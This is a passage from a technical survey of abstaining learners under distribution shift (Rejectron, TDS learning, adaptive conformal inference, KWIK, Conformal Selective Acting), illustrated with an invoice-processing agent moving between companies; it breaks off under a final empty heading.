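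This has to hold for every $P$, every $Q$ and every correct rule in the class, with $n$ growing no faster than a polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$. (The original definition limits the sum of the two probabilities to $\varepsilon$, while later papers limit each one.)

The error condition bounds the accepted-error rate at Company B, but it does not bound selective risk, the fraction of accepted calls that are wrong. If $\varepsilon=1\%$ and coverage at Company B is 5%, a fifth of the accepted calls could be wrong.

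It may look odd to limit rejections at the company the agent is leaving. No learner could limit them at Company B, though, because if every invoice there is unlike anything at Company A, abstaining on all of them may be the right response. What does follow is

$$\Pr_Q[g(X)=0]\ \le\ \Pr_P[g(X)=0]+d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q),$$

since one can draw an input from $Q$ by drawing from $P$ and replacing the result with probability $d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)$. In the double-tax example the distance is 0.298, so a PQ learner that rejects 1% of Company A's calls rejects at most about 31% of Company B's.

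This bound can be far too pessimistic. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a mushroom classifier trained on 100 equally common species and then used where ten species are equally common, nine of them familiar. The distance between the two distributions is 0.91, yet a learner that accepts every familiar species rejects only the new one, which makes up 10% of the inputs. But a learner that rejects 1% of inputs from $P$ could be rejecting an entire familiar species. If that species is among the nine, the learner rejects another 10% of the inputs in use.

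*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) assigns a fixed loss to each abstention instead of setting separate targets. Its bound on the total loss is the usual bound without shift, plus the loss per abstention times the distance between the training and test distributions. If an abstention counts as a tenth of an error, the shift in the double-tax example adds about 0.03 to the average loss, measured in errors per call.

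### Rejectron

The algorithm that achieves PQ learning, Rejectron, looks for evidence that the predictor could be wrong on many new inputs.

1. Fit a predictor $f$ to the labelled examples.
2. Search the class for a rival rule that agrees with $f$ on every labelled input but disagrees with it on as many of the still accepted new inputs as possible.
3. If the best rival disagrees on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs, stop.
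4. Otherwise abstain from now on wherever that rival and $f$ disagree, and return to step 2.

The signature rule example now has ten labelled amounts, from €100 to €1,000 in steps of €100, all marked no. The predictor answers no for every amount. Company B's ten amounts are €150, €320, €340, €350, €370, €610, €640, €660, €850 and €930, and $\varepsilon$ is 20%.

| Round | Best rival's interval | New amounts in dispute | Result |
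|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €301 to €399 | €320, €340, €350, €370 (40%) | abstain in this range |
| 2 | €601 to €699 | €610, €640, €660 (30%) | abstain in this range |
| 3 | any one remaining gap | at most one amount (10%) | stop |

The learner accepts €150, €850 and €930. If the true interval runs from €820 to €880, the learner makes one error, so its accepted-error rate is 10% and its selective risk is one in three. If Company A's future invoice amounts are spread evenly from €100 to €1,000, about 22% of them would also fall in the two rejected ranges, which are this wide because the learner has only ten labels.

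Step 2 can use any program that finds the rule with the fewest errors on a dataset. The developer builds an artificial dataset in which each labelled input appears $n+1$ times with the answer $f$ gives, and each accepted new input appears once with the opposite answer. The rule with the fewest errors on this dataset is the best rival, because disagreeing with $f$ on a single labelled input adds $n+1$ errors, more than all the new inputs together can add. Each round removes more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs, so there are at most $1/\varepsilon$ rounds.

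The error bound holds because the correct rule belongs to the class and agrees with $f$ on all the labelled inputs, which makes it a possible rival. If $f$ were wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the accepted new inputs, the correct rule would disagree with $f$ on all of those errors, and the algorithm could not have stopped. The algorithm never rejects a labelled input, because every rival agrees with $f$ on those inputs. The region it rejects is a combination of a few simple rules, and such a region is unlikely to contain much of the probability under $P$ if it contains none of $n$ draws from $P$.

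This argument also works when the new inputs aren't random draws. Goldwasser and colleagues also let an adversary read the program, the training data and the fitted predictor, and then alter any number of inputs in a test batch. The learner still makes few errors on that batch and rejects few of the inputs the adversary left alone. It must choose the predictor before the adversary acts and the region to reject afterwards, so it has to wait for a batch. An invoice agent could do this if it posts entries overnight, but not if it must answer each supplier immediately. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studies the version in which altered inputs arrive one at a time.

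A variant called URejectron ignores the labels. It looks for two rules that agree on all of Company A's inputs but disagree on many of Company B's, and rejects the inputs where they disagree. A developer can therefore compute the rejected region once and use it with any predictor from the class that fits the labelled data. The bounds are nearly the same, but the search is harder, and URejectron can reject inputs whose answer is certain from the labels. If Company A had marked €300 and €400 as yes, every interval consistent with the labels would include €350, and Rejectron would accept it. URejectron would still reject it, because some pairs of intervals agree on all of Company A's inputs but disagree on €350.

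### The price in examples

The bounds depend on the complexity of the class through its VC dimension, $d$, which is 2 for intervals. Rejectron's accepted-error rate is of order $\varepsilon$ and its rejection rate on $P$ is of order $d/(n\varepsilon)$, ignoring logarithms. Setting $\varepsilon=\sqrt{d/n}$ makes both of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. Without a shift, a learner that answers everything has an error rate of order $d/n$.

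With $d=10$ and $n=10{,}000$, and ignoring constants, that is

$$\sqrt{\frac{10}{10{,}000}}\approx3.2\%\quad\text{under arbitrary shift},\qquad\frac{10}{10{,}000}=0.1\%\quad\text{without shift}.$$

Bringing the shifted figure down to 0.1% would take ten million labelled examples.

No algorithm can avoid the square root for every class. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this with a construction. At these values of $d$ and $n$, Company A's invoices fall evenly into 80,000 types and Company B's into 894 of those types, and the correct answer is yes for exactly ten of the 894. After 10,000 labelled invoices, the learner has seen only about an eighth of the types and cannot tell the unseen ones apart. If it abstains on all the unseen types among the 894, it rejects about 1% of Company A's inputs. If it answers no to all of them, it is wrong on about 1% of Company B's. More unlabelled inputs do not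 help, because the learner would face this choice even if it knew exactly which types Company B uses.

The constants matter in practice. At $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=5\%$, the proved limits are 29% for rejections and 57% for accepted errors, which is almost no guarantee. With ten million examples of each kind, they fall to 1.2% and 2.3%. The real rates may be much lower, but the assurance would then come from experience with the algorithm, not from the theorem.

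### A fixed rule and imperfect labels

The error proof fails if the correct rule differs between the companies. In the software-licence example, Company B's rule contradicts Company A's labels and never appears among the rivals, so Rejectron could accept every licence and get every one wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give the example of a detector of illegal images when the law changes between training and use.

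The class must also contain a perfect rule, which is a strong assumption for accounting. A weaker assumption, known as the agnostic case, is that some rule in the class has an error rate of at most $\eta$ at both companies. Ordinary learning would then approach an error rate of $\eta$, but under arbitrary shift no learner can guarantee that accepted errors and rejections together stay below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$.

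This is because mistakes that are rare at Company A can become common at Company B. Take $\eta=1\%$ and 14 rare invoice types, each making up 0.5% of Company A's invoices. The correct answer for one of the types is yes, but Company A labels all 14 no. The correct rule contradicts the labels on only 0.5% of the invoices, which is within the 1% allowance. If Company B receives only these 14 types, in equal shares, answering no to all of them gives a 7% error rate, and abstaining on all of them would reject 7% of Company A's inputs.

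For $\eta=1\%$ the general lower limit is 3.5%. Rejectron's proved upper limits, even with unlimited data, are 30% for accepted errors and 57% for rejections, and the algorithm requires the value of $\eta$ in advance. Independent labelling mistakes by the accountants do less harm, as long as each label is more likely right than wrong. In that case, the learner can first use extra labelled examples to clean the labels, but the proof requires on the order of $dn^2$ of them, or a billion in the running example.

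PQ learning also takes $Q$ as given, but an agent's actions partly determine its later inputs. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel et al.) extends Rejectron to whole runs with the SeqRejectron algorithm.

### The handwritten-letter experiments

Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on 56,000 images of eight handwritten lower-case letters. A random forest trained on these letters misclassified 3.6% of similar images, and a small neural network misclassified 1.3%. They used two test sets, each with 48,000 images, half of them ordinary lower-case letters. The other half of the first set was capitals of the same eight letters. For the other half of the second set, an adversary found one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies of it, changing the brightness of one pixel in each copy by at most 4 levels out of 256.

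The experiments used only the simplest form of URejectron, which trains a model to tell old images from new ones and rejects the images that look most clearly new. On both test sets, at suitable thresholds, this rejected few ordinary letters and left few errors among the accepted test images. The paper reports the results as curves of selective risk, a stricter measure than the accepted-error rate in its theorems.

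For comparison they ran SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns to abstain from labelled data alone.

| SelectiveNet on | Rejected | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letters | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| Test set with capitals | 45.89% | 0.81% |
| Test set with repeated errors | 24.04% | 76.78% |

The last error rate presumably refers to the altered images only, since ordinary letters made up half of that test set and SelectiveNet rarely misread those. SelectiveNet also did well on the capitals, so unlabelled inputs were essential only against the adversary. The experiment is also easy for URejectron, because 3,000 near-identical copies are simple to recognise. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) builds on Rejectron to detect harmful shifts.

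### What a computer can do in reasonable time

Rejectron relies on a program that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any dataset. That task is NP-hard even for half-spaces, which are rules that answer yes on one side of a flat boundary. No fast general method is known for NP-hard problems, and most computer scientists expect none exists. Training a model to separate old inputs from new ones, as in the letter experiments, is easier but can fail.

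*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) shows the failure with four points on a circle and rules that divide the circle with a straight line through its centre. Company A's inputs lie at east and west, and Company B adds inputs at north and south. The labels at east and west don't determine the labels at north and south, so the learner has to reject the two new points. But no line through the centre puts both of them on the same side, so no rule in the class can separate the new points from the old ones.

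The Slice-and-Dice algorithm first splits the inputs by the predictor's answer. East and north might both fall in the yes part, where a line through the centre can separate them. Within the no part, the algorithm labels all the new inputs yes, keeps the old labels, and searches for a rule that answers yes to as many new inputs as possible but to almost no old input labelled no. It rejects the inputs for which this rule answers yes, and repeats until the rule it finds answers yes to few new inputs. It does the same in the yes part, with yes and no swapped. In the no part, the correct rule always satisfies the search's condition because it answers no to every old input labelled no. It also answers yes to every new input that the predictor wrongly labelled no, so the procedure continues as long as many errors remain.

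Finding rules that avoid one kind of error in this way is called reliable learning. Kalai and Kanade prove that a class permits efficient PQ learning exactly when it permits efficient reliable learning. PQ learning seems to be harder than ordinary learning without noise but easier than learning with arbitrary noise. Parities, which ask whether an odd number of chosen bits are 1, are PQ-learnable because the learner can reject any input whose answer does not follow from the labelled ones by addition. Conjunctions, which ask whether all of the chosen bits are 1, are easy to learn without a shift, but an efficient PQ learner for them would also solve DNF learning, the problem Valiant posed in 1984 of learning any OR of several conjunctions.

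Efficient algorithms become possible if Company A's inputs follow a well-behaved distribution, even if Company B's inputs are unrestricted. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) gave the first PQ learners for this setting whose running time is not exponential in the number of input features. The method looks for a polynomial in the features whose average square is much larger on Company B's inputs than on Company A's. Where that polynomial is large, nearly all the inputs must be Company B's, so the learner removes that region and looks for another polynomial.

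For half-spaces with $D$ features, Gaussian training inputs and no label noise, the running time is $D^{O(\log 1/\varepsilon)}$. With label noise, the exponent grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^4$, which is 10,000 at $\varepsilon=10\%$, ignoring constants. These results show what is possible in principle, but the noisy version is too slow to run at a useful accuracy.

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) also fits a polynomial to the labelled data and then filters the new inputs. If it may reject a fraction $r$ of the old inputs, its error on the new inputs it accepts is at most $(\lambda+e)/r$, where $e$ is the predictor's error at the old company and $\lambda$ is the smallest sum of old and new error that any single rule in the class achieves. If $\lambda+e=1\%$, allowing 10% rejections gives a 10% error bound, so the square-root penalty appears here as well.

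### Accepting or rejecting a whole test set

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, made the problem easier by allowing only one decision for the whole new distribution. Their learner, a TDS learner for short, also receives labelled old inputs and unlabelled new ones. It either rejects the new distribution outright or returns a predictor for all of it. With high probability, two conditions hold:

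- **Soundness.** If the learner accepts, its predictor is wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs.
- **Completeness.** If the old and new distributions are identical, the learner accepts.

An accepted distribution has 100% coverage, so the bound on accepted errors also bounds selective risk. PQ learning has no comparable guarantee. But Company B may get no service at all, because its whole distribution can be rejected.

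Their main test compares moments, the averages of products of up to $k$ features. If each invoice has two features, an amount and a payment period, and $k=2$, the moments are the averages of the two features, of their squares and of their product. If any moment differs noticeably between the companies, the learner rejects. Otherwise it fits the best polynomial of degree $k$ to the labelled data and uses the polynomial's sign as its answer. This works for classes in which each rule lies between two polynomials that are close together on average. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so matching moments ensure that a small difference at Company A stays small at Company B.

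In the agnostic case the error bound is proportional to $\lambda$ rather than to a square root, and Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove that no TDS learner can do better. The bound can be this low because the learner may refuse whenever the distributions differ at all. This is also a weakness in practice, since a move between companies always changes the distribution in some way. The moment test can reject a distribution whose distance from the old one is far smaller than $\varepsilon$. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan fixed this with TDS learners that must accept when the distance is at most a constant times $\varepsilon$.

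*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends efficient TDS learning to networks of any constant depth with smooth enough activation functions. For sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, the running time is polynomial. The training inputs must be bounded and satisfy a moment condition. The method trains its own predictor, so it does not certify an existing language model. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for the agnostic case and proves that meeting it is at least as hard as ordinary agnostic learning.

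### Why the two models are equivalent

A TDS learner is easy to build from a PQ learner. It runs the PQ learner and counts how many of Company B's inputs the PQ learner rejects. If many are rejected, the distributions must differ, so the TDS learner rejects the whole set. If only a few are rejected, it answers those arbitrarily, which adds only a few errors.

*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves the reverse, that any TDS learner that works for every training distribution can be turned into a PQ learner with only a polynomial increase in running time and data. This is surprising because a verdict on a whole test set doesn't identify which inputs are to blame.

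Suppose a TDS learner examines 1,000 unlabelled inputs. It accepts 99% of the time if they all come from Company A and 59% of the time if they all come from Company B. If we replace Company A's inputs with Company B's one at a time, the acceptance rate falls by 40 percentage points in total, so at least one of the 1,000 replacements lowers it by at least 0.04 points. If we fix the other 999 inputs at that step, the learner becomes a test of a single input that accepts Company A's inputs slightly more often than Company B's.

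A test this weak is useless alone, but boosting can combine many weak tests into a strong one. Standard boosting reweights the inputs after each round, which causes trouble here. If the TDS learner accepts the reweighted inputs, its predictor is certified only for those weights. Klivans, Patel and colleagues instead use the weak tests to sort inputs into regions and run the TDS learner again inside each region, until every region falls under one of three cases:

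- The TDS learner accepts the region, so its predictor is good there, and the system uses it.
- Nearly everything in the region comes from Company B, so the system abstains. This rejects few of Company A's inputs.
- Nearly everything in the region comes from Company A, so any answer will do. This causes few errors at Company B.

The construction is useful as a proof but hardly practical, because the number of sorting layers grows with the square of the number of inputs the TDS learner examines. In this example, that means millions of layers.

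Without assumptions about Company A's inputs, TDS learning is as hard as PQ learning, so an efficient TDS learner for half-spaces would also solve DNF learning, which was still an open problem in May 2026. There is therefore a computational reason for the efficient algorithms to assume structured training distributions.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues also found a way around this barrier for half-spaces. Their learner may choose inputs and ask for their correct labels before it sees anything from the new distribution. It uses the answers to locate the boundary precisely, then accepts only inputs far enough from the boundary that the remaining uncertainty cannot change their label. If too few inputs lie that far away, it rescales the data until a reasonable fraction do, labels those, and repeats this on the rest. The resulting PQ learner is efficient for every pair of distributions. Company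 A's accountants could answer such questions about invented invoices before the move, provided that a half-space describes how they decide.

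## Updating the abstention rule from feedback during use

Rejectron needs a batch of Company B's invoices before it can decide where to abstain, and its error bound fails if Company B's correct answers contradict Company A's. Feedback from Company B can remove both limits. Suppose an accountant there checks each call soon after the agent proposes it. If Company B books software licences as assets, the first few corrections will show this. The abstention rule can tighten after errors and loosen after correct calls. Some guarantees for such rules hold for any sequence of calls, exchangeable or not, because their proofs depend only on how the rule responds to its own errors.

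### Adaptive conformal inference

Split conformal prediction fixes a target miss rate $\alpha$ and computes one cutoff from it. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replaced the fixed rate with a working level $\alpha_t$ that changes after every prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t).$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the prediction set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With $\alpha=10\%$ and $\gamma=0.01$, a miss lowers the working level by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger, and a hit raises it by 0.001. One miss cancels nine hits, so the level has no net change when one set in ten misses.

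The proof has two steps. First, the level cannot wander far. Below 0, the set contains every possible answer, so it cannot miss and the level rises again. Above 1, the set is empty, so it must miss and the level falls. The level therefore stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Second, adding up $T$ updates gives

$$\alpha_{T+1}=\alpha_1+\gamma\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\alpha-\text{err}_t).$$

Since the left side is confined, the sum on the right is too, and dividing by $\gamma T$ gives

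$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

The method allows data from any source, including an adversary. Gibbs and Candès tested it on daily stock volatility with a 90% target. Coverage averaged over two years stayed about as close to 90% as the average of independent coin flips with a 90% chance of success would. When the level was fixed, the sets for Fannie Mae shares failed during the 2008 financial crisis.

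### The bound over 50 calls

For one invoice run, take $T=50$, $\gamma=0.01$ and $\alpha=\alpha_1=0.1$. The bound is

$$\frac{0.9+0.01}{0.01\times50}=1.82.$$

Two rates between 0 and 1 can never differ by more than 1, so this value of the bound is uninformative. The bound falls to 5 percentage points after 1,820 calls.

The level cannot fall below −0.01, so at most 15 of the 50 sets can miss, which is 30% against a target of 10%. An agent that acts only when its set holds a single answer can reach this limit if every such answer is wrong. The agent acts on the first 12 calls, and the misses push the level below zero. It abstains for nine calls while the level climbs back, acts wrongly once, abstains for nine more, and so on. After 50 calls it has acted 15 times and been wrong every time. If the pattern continues forever, the miss rate converges to exactly 10%, as the theorem guarantees, while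 the selective risk stays at 100%. The theorem concerns set coverage, and it bounds selective risk no better than split conformal prediction does.

A larger step tightens the bound. With $\gamma=1$, the bound is 3.8 points after 50 calls, but a single miss then makes the agent abstain on about the next nine calls, whatever they are. Step size matters a lot in practice, and *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) lists four later methods that try to reduce this sensitivity. One comes from Gibbs and Candès' follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), which also bounds set coverage over shorter periods if the scores are distributed smoothly enough. Their original short-term result required a shift of known size, data from a hidden Markov model and a predictor that is never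 refitted.

### Knows what it knows

A bound on the long-run average error still allows many errors early on. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) requires the probability of even one inaccurate answer during a run to stay below $\delta$. In its KWIK framework, an adversary chooses the inputs, and the learner either answers or says "I don't know". The learner receives the correct answer only after saying "I don't know". The theory bounds the number of abstentions under these conditions.

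Li and colleagues had reinforcement learning in mind, where the learner's choices affect what it sees next. The guarantee still holds in that setting because it does not depend on where the inputs come from. The feedback also matches what an agent processing invoices might receive. When the agent abstains, an accountant does the work and reveals the right answer, but when it acts, its answer may go unchecked.

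With a finite class $H$ of candidate rules and noise-free answers, the learner can use the unanimity strategy of El-Yaniv and Wiener, predicting only when all the remaining rules agree. After each abstention, it receives a label that eliminates at least one rule, so it abstains at most $|H|-1$ times. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever present, unless another particular regular is there to keep the peace. With 20 regulars, there are 380 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the learner abstains at most 379 times, although more than a million different groups could turn up.

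However, avoiding all mistakes can require a very large number of abstentions. Suppose the correct answer is yes only when every condition in an unknown subset of $n$ possible conditions holds. A learner that must always answer can answer no when unsure and make at most $n+1$ mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need on the order of $2^{n/2}$ abstentions. With 40 conditions, that means at most 41 mistakes for the first learner and about a million abstentions for the second. If the unknown rule is a payment limit that could be any amount, the number of abstentions is unbounded, because an adversary can always pick an amount between the highest one known to be within the limit and the lowest one known to exceed it.

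Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, allowed a fixed number of mistakes and gave an algorithm that minimises abstentions for any finite class of rules, though it is slow in general. Allowing even one mistake can greatly reduce the number of abstentions. Suppose there are 10,000 rules, and the learner follows the majority whenever at most 100 rules disagree with it, abstaining otherwise. Every abstention then eliminates at least 101 rules, so there can be at most 99. If an answer is wrong, at most 100 rules survive, and the unanimity strategy needs at most 99 further abstentions. The total is at most 198, compared with up to 9,999 when no mistakes are allowed. This assumes that the mistake is discovered and that the company can tolerate it. Learners that ask a mentor are meant for cases where it cannot.

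### Ordinary inputs mixed with injected ones

KWIK treats every input as an adversary's choice, but most of Company B's invoices are presumably ordinary. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) studied a mix of adversarial and ordinary inputs in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*. In each round, the input is drawn independently from a fixed "clean" distribution unless an adversary injects one of its choice. The learner answers or abstains without knowing which kind of input it is, and then receives the correct answer. Every mistake counts against the learner, but abstentions count only on clean inputs. The setting assumes that one rule from a known class is correct on every input, including injected ones.

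A payment limit is now easy to learn. The learner abstains between the highest known "no" and the lowest known "yes", and never errs. After $n$ clean invoices, the next clean one lands in that gap with probability at most $2/(n+1)$, because only two of the $n+1$ amounts can be neighbours of the limit. Summed over 10,000 rounds, this bound allows about 18 clean abstentions on average. For intervals, as in the signature rule, a learner that never errs may have to abstain on everything, so it must risk some wrong answers and choose when to answer so that it learns a lot from each mistake.

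To measure how much remains to be learned, Goel and colleagues use shattering. A version space $V$ shatters $k$ inputs if its rules can label them in all $2^k$ ways. Let $\rho_k(V)$ be the probability that $V$ shatters $k$ fresh clean inputs. Their algorithm works on one $k$ at a time, starting from the VC dimension $d$, and makes at most about $d^2\ln T$ mistakes and $6d$ clean abstentions in expectation. Blanchard and colleagues removed a factor of $d$ from both by combining all the levels in one weighted potential:

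$$\Theta_\beta(V)=\sum_{k=0}^{d}\beta^k\rho_k(V).$$

For each input, the learner computes what the potential would be if the answer were yes and if it were no. It abstains if both values exceed three quarters of the current potential. Otherwise it gives the answer with the larger value.

A mistake means that the true answer was the one with the smaller value, so the potential shrinks to at most three quarters of what it was. It starts no higher than $(1+\beta)^d$ and never drops below 1, which leaves room for at most

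$$\frac{d\ln(1+\beta)}{\ln(4/3)}$$

mistakes. For abstentions, both values can be large only if the new input, added to sets that $V$ already shatters, often gives larger shattered sets. Each such extension moves up one level, where the weight is $\beta$ times greater, so extensions can account for only a small part of the potential on average. A clean input therefore triggers an abstention with probability at most $2/\beta$, or $2T/\beta$ expected clean abstentions in total.

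The table works this out for $d=10$ and $T=10{,}000$.

| $\beta$ | Mistakes, at most | Expected clean abstentions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 160 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 240 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 320 | 2 |

The earlier algorithm's limits are about 920 mistakes and 60 clean abstentions. The limit on mistakes grows with the logarithm of $T$, so it is only about 480 for a million rounds when $\beta$ is also a million. But for one run of 50 calls with $\beta=50$, the limit is 136 mistakes, which is more than the number of calls.

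If all 10,000 inputs are clean, 320 mistakes give a selective risk of about 3.2%. If most inputs are injected and the learner abstains on nearly all of those, 320 mistakes could be a large share of the inputs it accepts.

### When the clean distribution is unknown

Company B cannot compute $\rho_k$ without knowing what its ordinary invoices look like. Estimating $\rho_k$ from past invoices is unsafe because an adversary could resubmit one old invoice a thousand times, which would distort the estimate without changing the clean distribution.

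Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee that covers every class with finite VC dimension. It assumes an oblivious adversary, which fixes all its injections in advance. Their algorithm combines many weak learners and makes on the order of $T^{3a}$ mistakes and $d^2T^{1-a}$ clean abstentions, ignoring logarithms, for any chosen $a$ up to 1/3. They also proved that for some classes, every learner makes at least on the order of $T^{a}$ mistakes or $T^{1-a}$ clean abstentions.

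Nine months later, Blanchard and colleagues closed the gap with bounds of $T^{a}$ mistakes and $dT^{1-a}$ clean abstentions, and a matching lower bound. Instead of estimating a probability, their potential adds up weights for the sets of past inputs whose labels would still be undetermined if the learner knew only the other labels. Only a limited number of positions in the history can be "bad", meaning that the learner would abstain if that input came last. The clean inputs, unlike the rest of the stream, are exchangeable (equally likely to have arrived in any order), so a clean current input is rarely bad.

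When the two error counts are balanced, both are of order $\sqrt{dT}$, which is about 316 for $d=10$ and $T=10{,}000$. With constants included, the proven upper bound on mistakes is about 1,800, or 18% of all rounds.

An agent's own actions affect its later inputs, and a supplier can react to which invoices get paid, so the agent needs protection against an adaptive adversary. The reordering argument fails in this setting because a different order of clean invoices would have led to different injections. Blanchard and colleagues still obtain nearly the same trade-off for some structured classes, including linear classifiers, with a factor of $p^5$ for $p$ features. Yu and Blanchard had left the case of general classes open.

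All these results assume that a single rule gives every correct answer. The thesis *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) handles random label noise, but only for payment-limit rules and a known clean distribution. It also corrects parts of the 2023 argument for unknown distributions.

### Labels hidden after an abstention

Under censored feedback, the learner finds out the correct answer only if it answered, the reverse of the KWIK arrangement. When the clean distribution is known, this restriction does no harm, because the weighted-potential learner updates its version space only after mistakes, and it can make a mistake only when it answers.

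When the distribution is unknown, storing the labels the learner receives would fail because its own decisions would select which inputs enter the history, and the clean ones would no longer be exchangeable. Blanchard and colleagues instead keep every input without its label and use labels only after mistakes, to narrow the version space, which they reset at regular intervals. Against an oblivious adversary, this gives the same balanced rate up to a constant factor, provided $T$ is large enough compared with $d$. The theory does not cover unreported mistakes, so if no one at Company B noticed a wrong payment, the agent would learn nothing from it.

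### One bet for each threshold

If a check follows every call, an operator may be able to bound selective risk itself at every moment, again using Ville's inequality. To prove the inequality, suppose the auditor starts with one unit of wealth and bets at fair or worse odds. The auditor's expected wealth then never exceeds one unit, even if the auditor plans to stop as soon as wealth reaches $1/\delta$. If wealth reaches $1/\delta$ with probability $p$, the expected wealth at the stop is at least $p/\delta$, so $p\le\delta$.

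Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, run one such bet for each of 15 candidate thresholds. Their setting is a language model inside, say, a hospital, with a verifier (a program that checks each output) and a contract that caps failures among released outputs. The score measures doubt, so a larger threshold $q$ releases more. For each $q$, the wealth is

$$E_t(q)=\prod_{s=1}^{t}\Big(1-\lambda_s(q)\,A_s(q)\,(W_s-\alpha)\Big).$$

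$A_s(q)$ is 1 if threshold $q$ would release output $s$, and $W_s$ is 1 if the output fails verification. For each threshold, the method bets against the hypothesis that the threshold is unsafe, setting the stake $\lambda_s(q)$ before the verifier gives its verdict. The threshold's wealth grows when released outputs pass. The method certifies a threshold once its wealth reaches $2\times15/\delta$, or 600 for $\delta=5\%$, and releases outputs under the largest certified threshold. If the failure rate rises with $q$, every threshold below a safe one is also safe, and the largest releases the most outputs.

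Certification can take a long time. With a 5% target and no errors so far, the paper's formula sets the stake at about 0.055. Each correct release then multiplies the wealth by 1.0028, and an error would multiply it by 0.947, so certification takes about 2,300 consecutive correct releases. With a 1% target, it takes about 63,000. The largest valid stake would reduce these numbers to 125 and 637, but a single error would then leave the wealth permanently at zero. Khosravi and Huo shorten the wait by starting the bets on calibration data. This is sound only if a threshold that was safe on that data is still safe in use, so an agent deployed at Company B cannot simply start its bets on Company A's records.

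### What the theorem assumes

The main theorem of Khosravi and Huo holds with probability at least $1-2\delta$, at all times at once, under these conditions:

- The model and its scores for each round are fixed before that round's verdict arrives, and the verdict affects only later rounds.
- A larger threshold releases everything a smaller one does, and the failure rate among releases never falls as the threshold rises.
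- Within each period between resets, called an epoch, the largest safe threshold never goes down.
- The operator states a drift budget for each epoch that is at least as large as the actual drift in the risk of safe thresholds.

The theorem also treats the verifier's verdict as the truth. The running selective risk is then at most $\alpha$, plus the average drift budget, plus a term that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ released outputs. The theorem doesn't specify the constants in that last term. If the main constant were 1, the term would add about 30 percentage points to the bound after 50 releases and 2.3 after 10,000.

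The data need not be exchangeable, but the condition on the largest safe threshold rules out the shifts an operator would fear most. Suppose the agent is certified when 0.2% of accepted calls involve tax-inclusive invoices, and the share then jumps to 30%. The basic version never withdraws a certificate, so the agent keeps posting while the verifier reports repeated errors. A second version resets everything on a preset schedule and takes roughly 100 to 400 rounds to recertify each time. Its guarantee holds only if the safe threshold falls by no more than one grid step between resets.

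### Results over 480 and 160 streams

Khosravi and Huo first tested the method on 480 streams built from eight sets of medical, legal, financial, scientific and mathematical questions, with targets from 5% to 30%. The running error rate never exceeded the target, a stronger result than the theorem guarantees. In the paper's main comparison, which used one target per question set, the method released 52.7% of outputs on average. It also had no violations in 100 streams with a model that kept learning between rounds.

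In the other 160 streams, ten for each of 16 settings, the questions appear in adversarial orders. In the table, a violation means that the running error rate exceeded the target.

| Method | Streams with a violation | Settings with nothing released | Mean error rate among released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 of 160 | 9 of 16 | 3.2% |
| Conformal risk control | 36 of 160 | 9 of 16 | 4.2% |
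| Learn then Test | 40 of 160 | 10 of 16 | 6.8% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 135 of 160 | 0 of 16 | 13.7% |
| Releasing everything | 160 of 160 | 0 of 16 | 25.3% |

Zero violations is a strong result, but in nine settings the method achieved it by abstaining throughout, so 90 of the 160 streams provide no information about its errors. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes "non-refusing deployment on every cell". Adaptive conformal inference is not guaranteed to stay under the target at every moment.

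### A verdict in every round

Conformal Selective Acting needs the verifier's verdict in every round, including rounds in which it abstains, because its bets on uncertified thresholds depend on outputs that only those thresholds would have released. If the operator checks only released outputs, the method can never certify a more permissive threshold, and an agent that starts with no certified threshold can never act.

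The verifier can instead check a random sample of outputs. If it examines 10% of them and each result counts ten times, the guarantee still holds, but the limit on the expected wait grows up to tenfold. At Company B, the "verifier" for a booking decision is an accountant. A program that only checks the arithmetic would pass a correct sum sent to the wrong supplier, and that error would count as a success under the guarantee. Where a program can judge an output instantly and reliably, the operator could run it first and release only what passes. The method is therefore most useful when reliable verdicts come too late to block the action. E-valuator applies e-processes to whole action sequences.

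### Feedback on answers only

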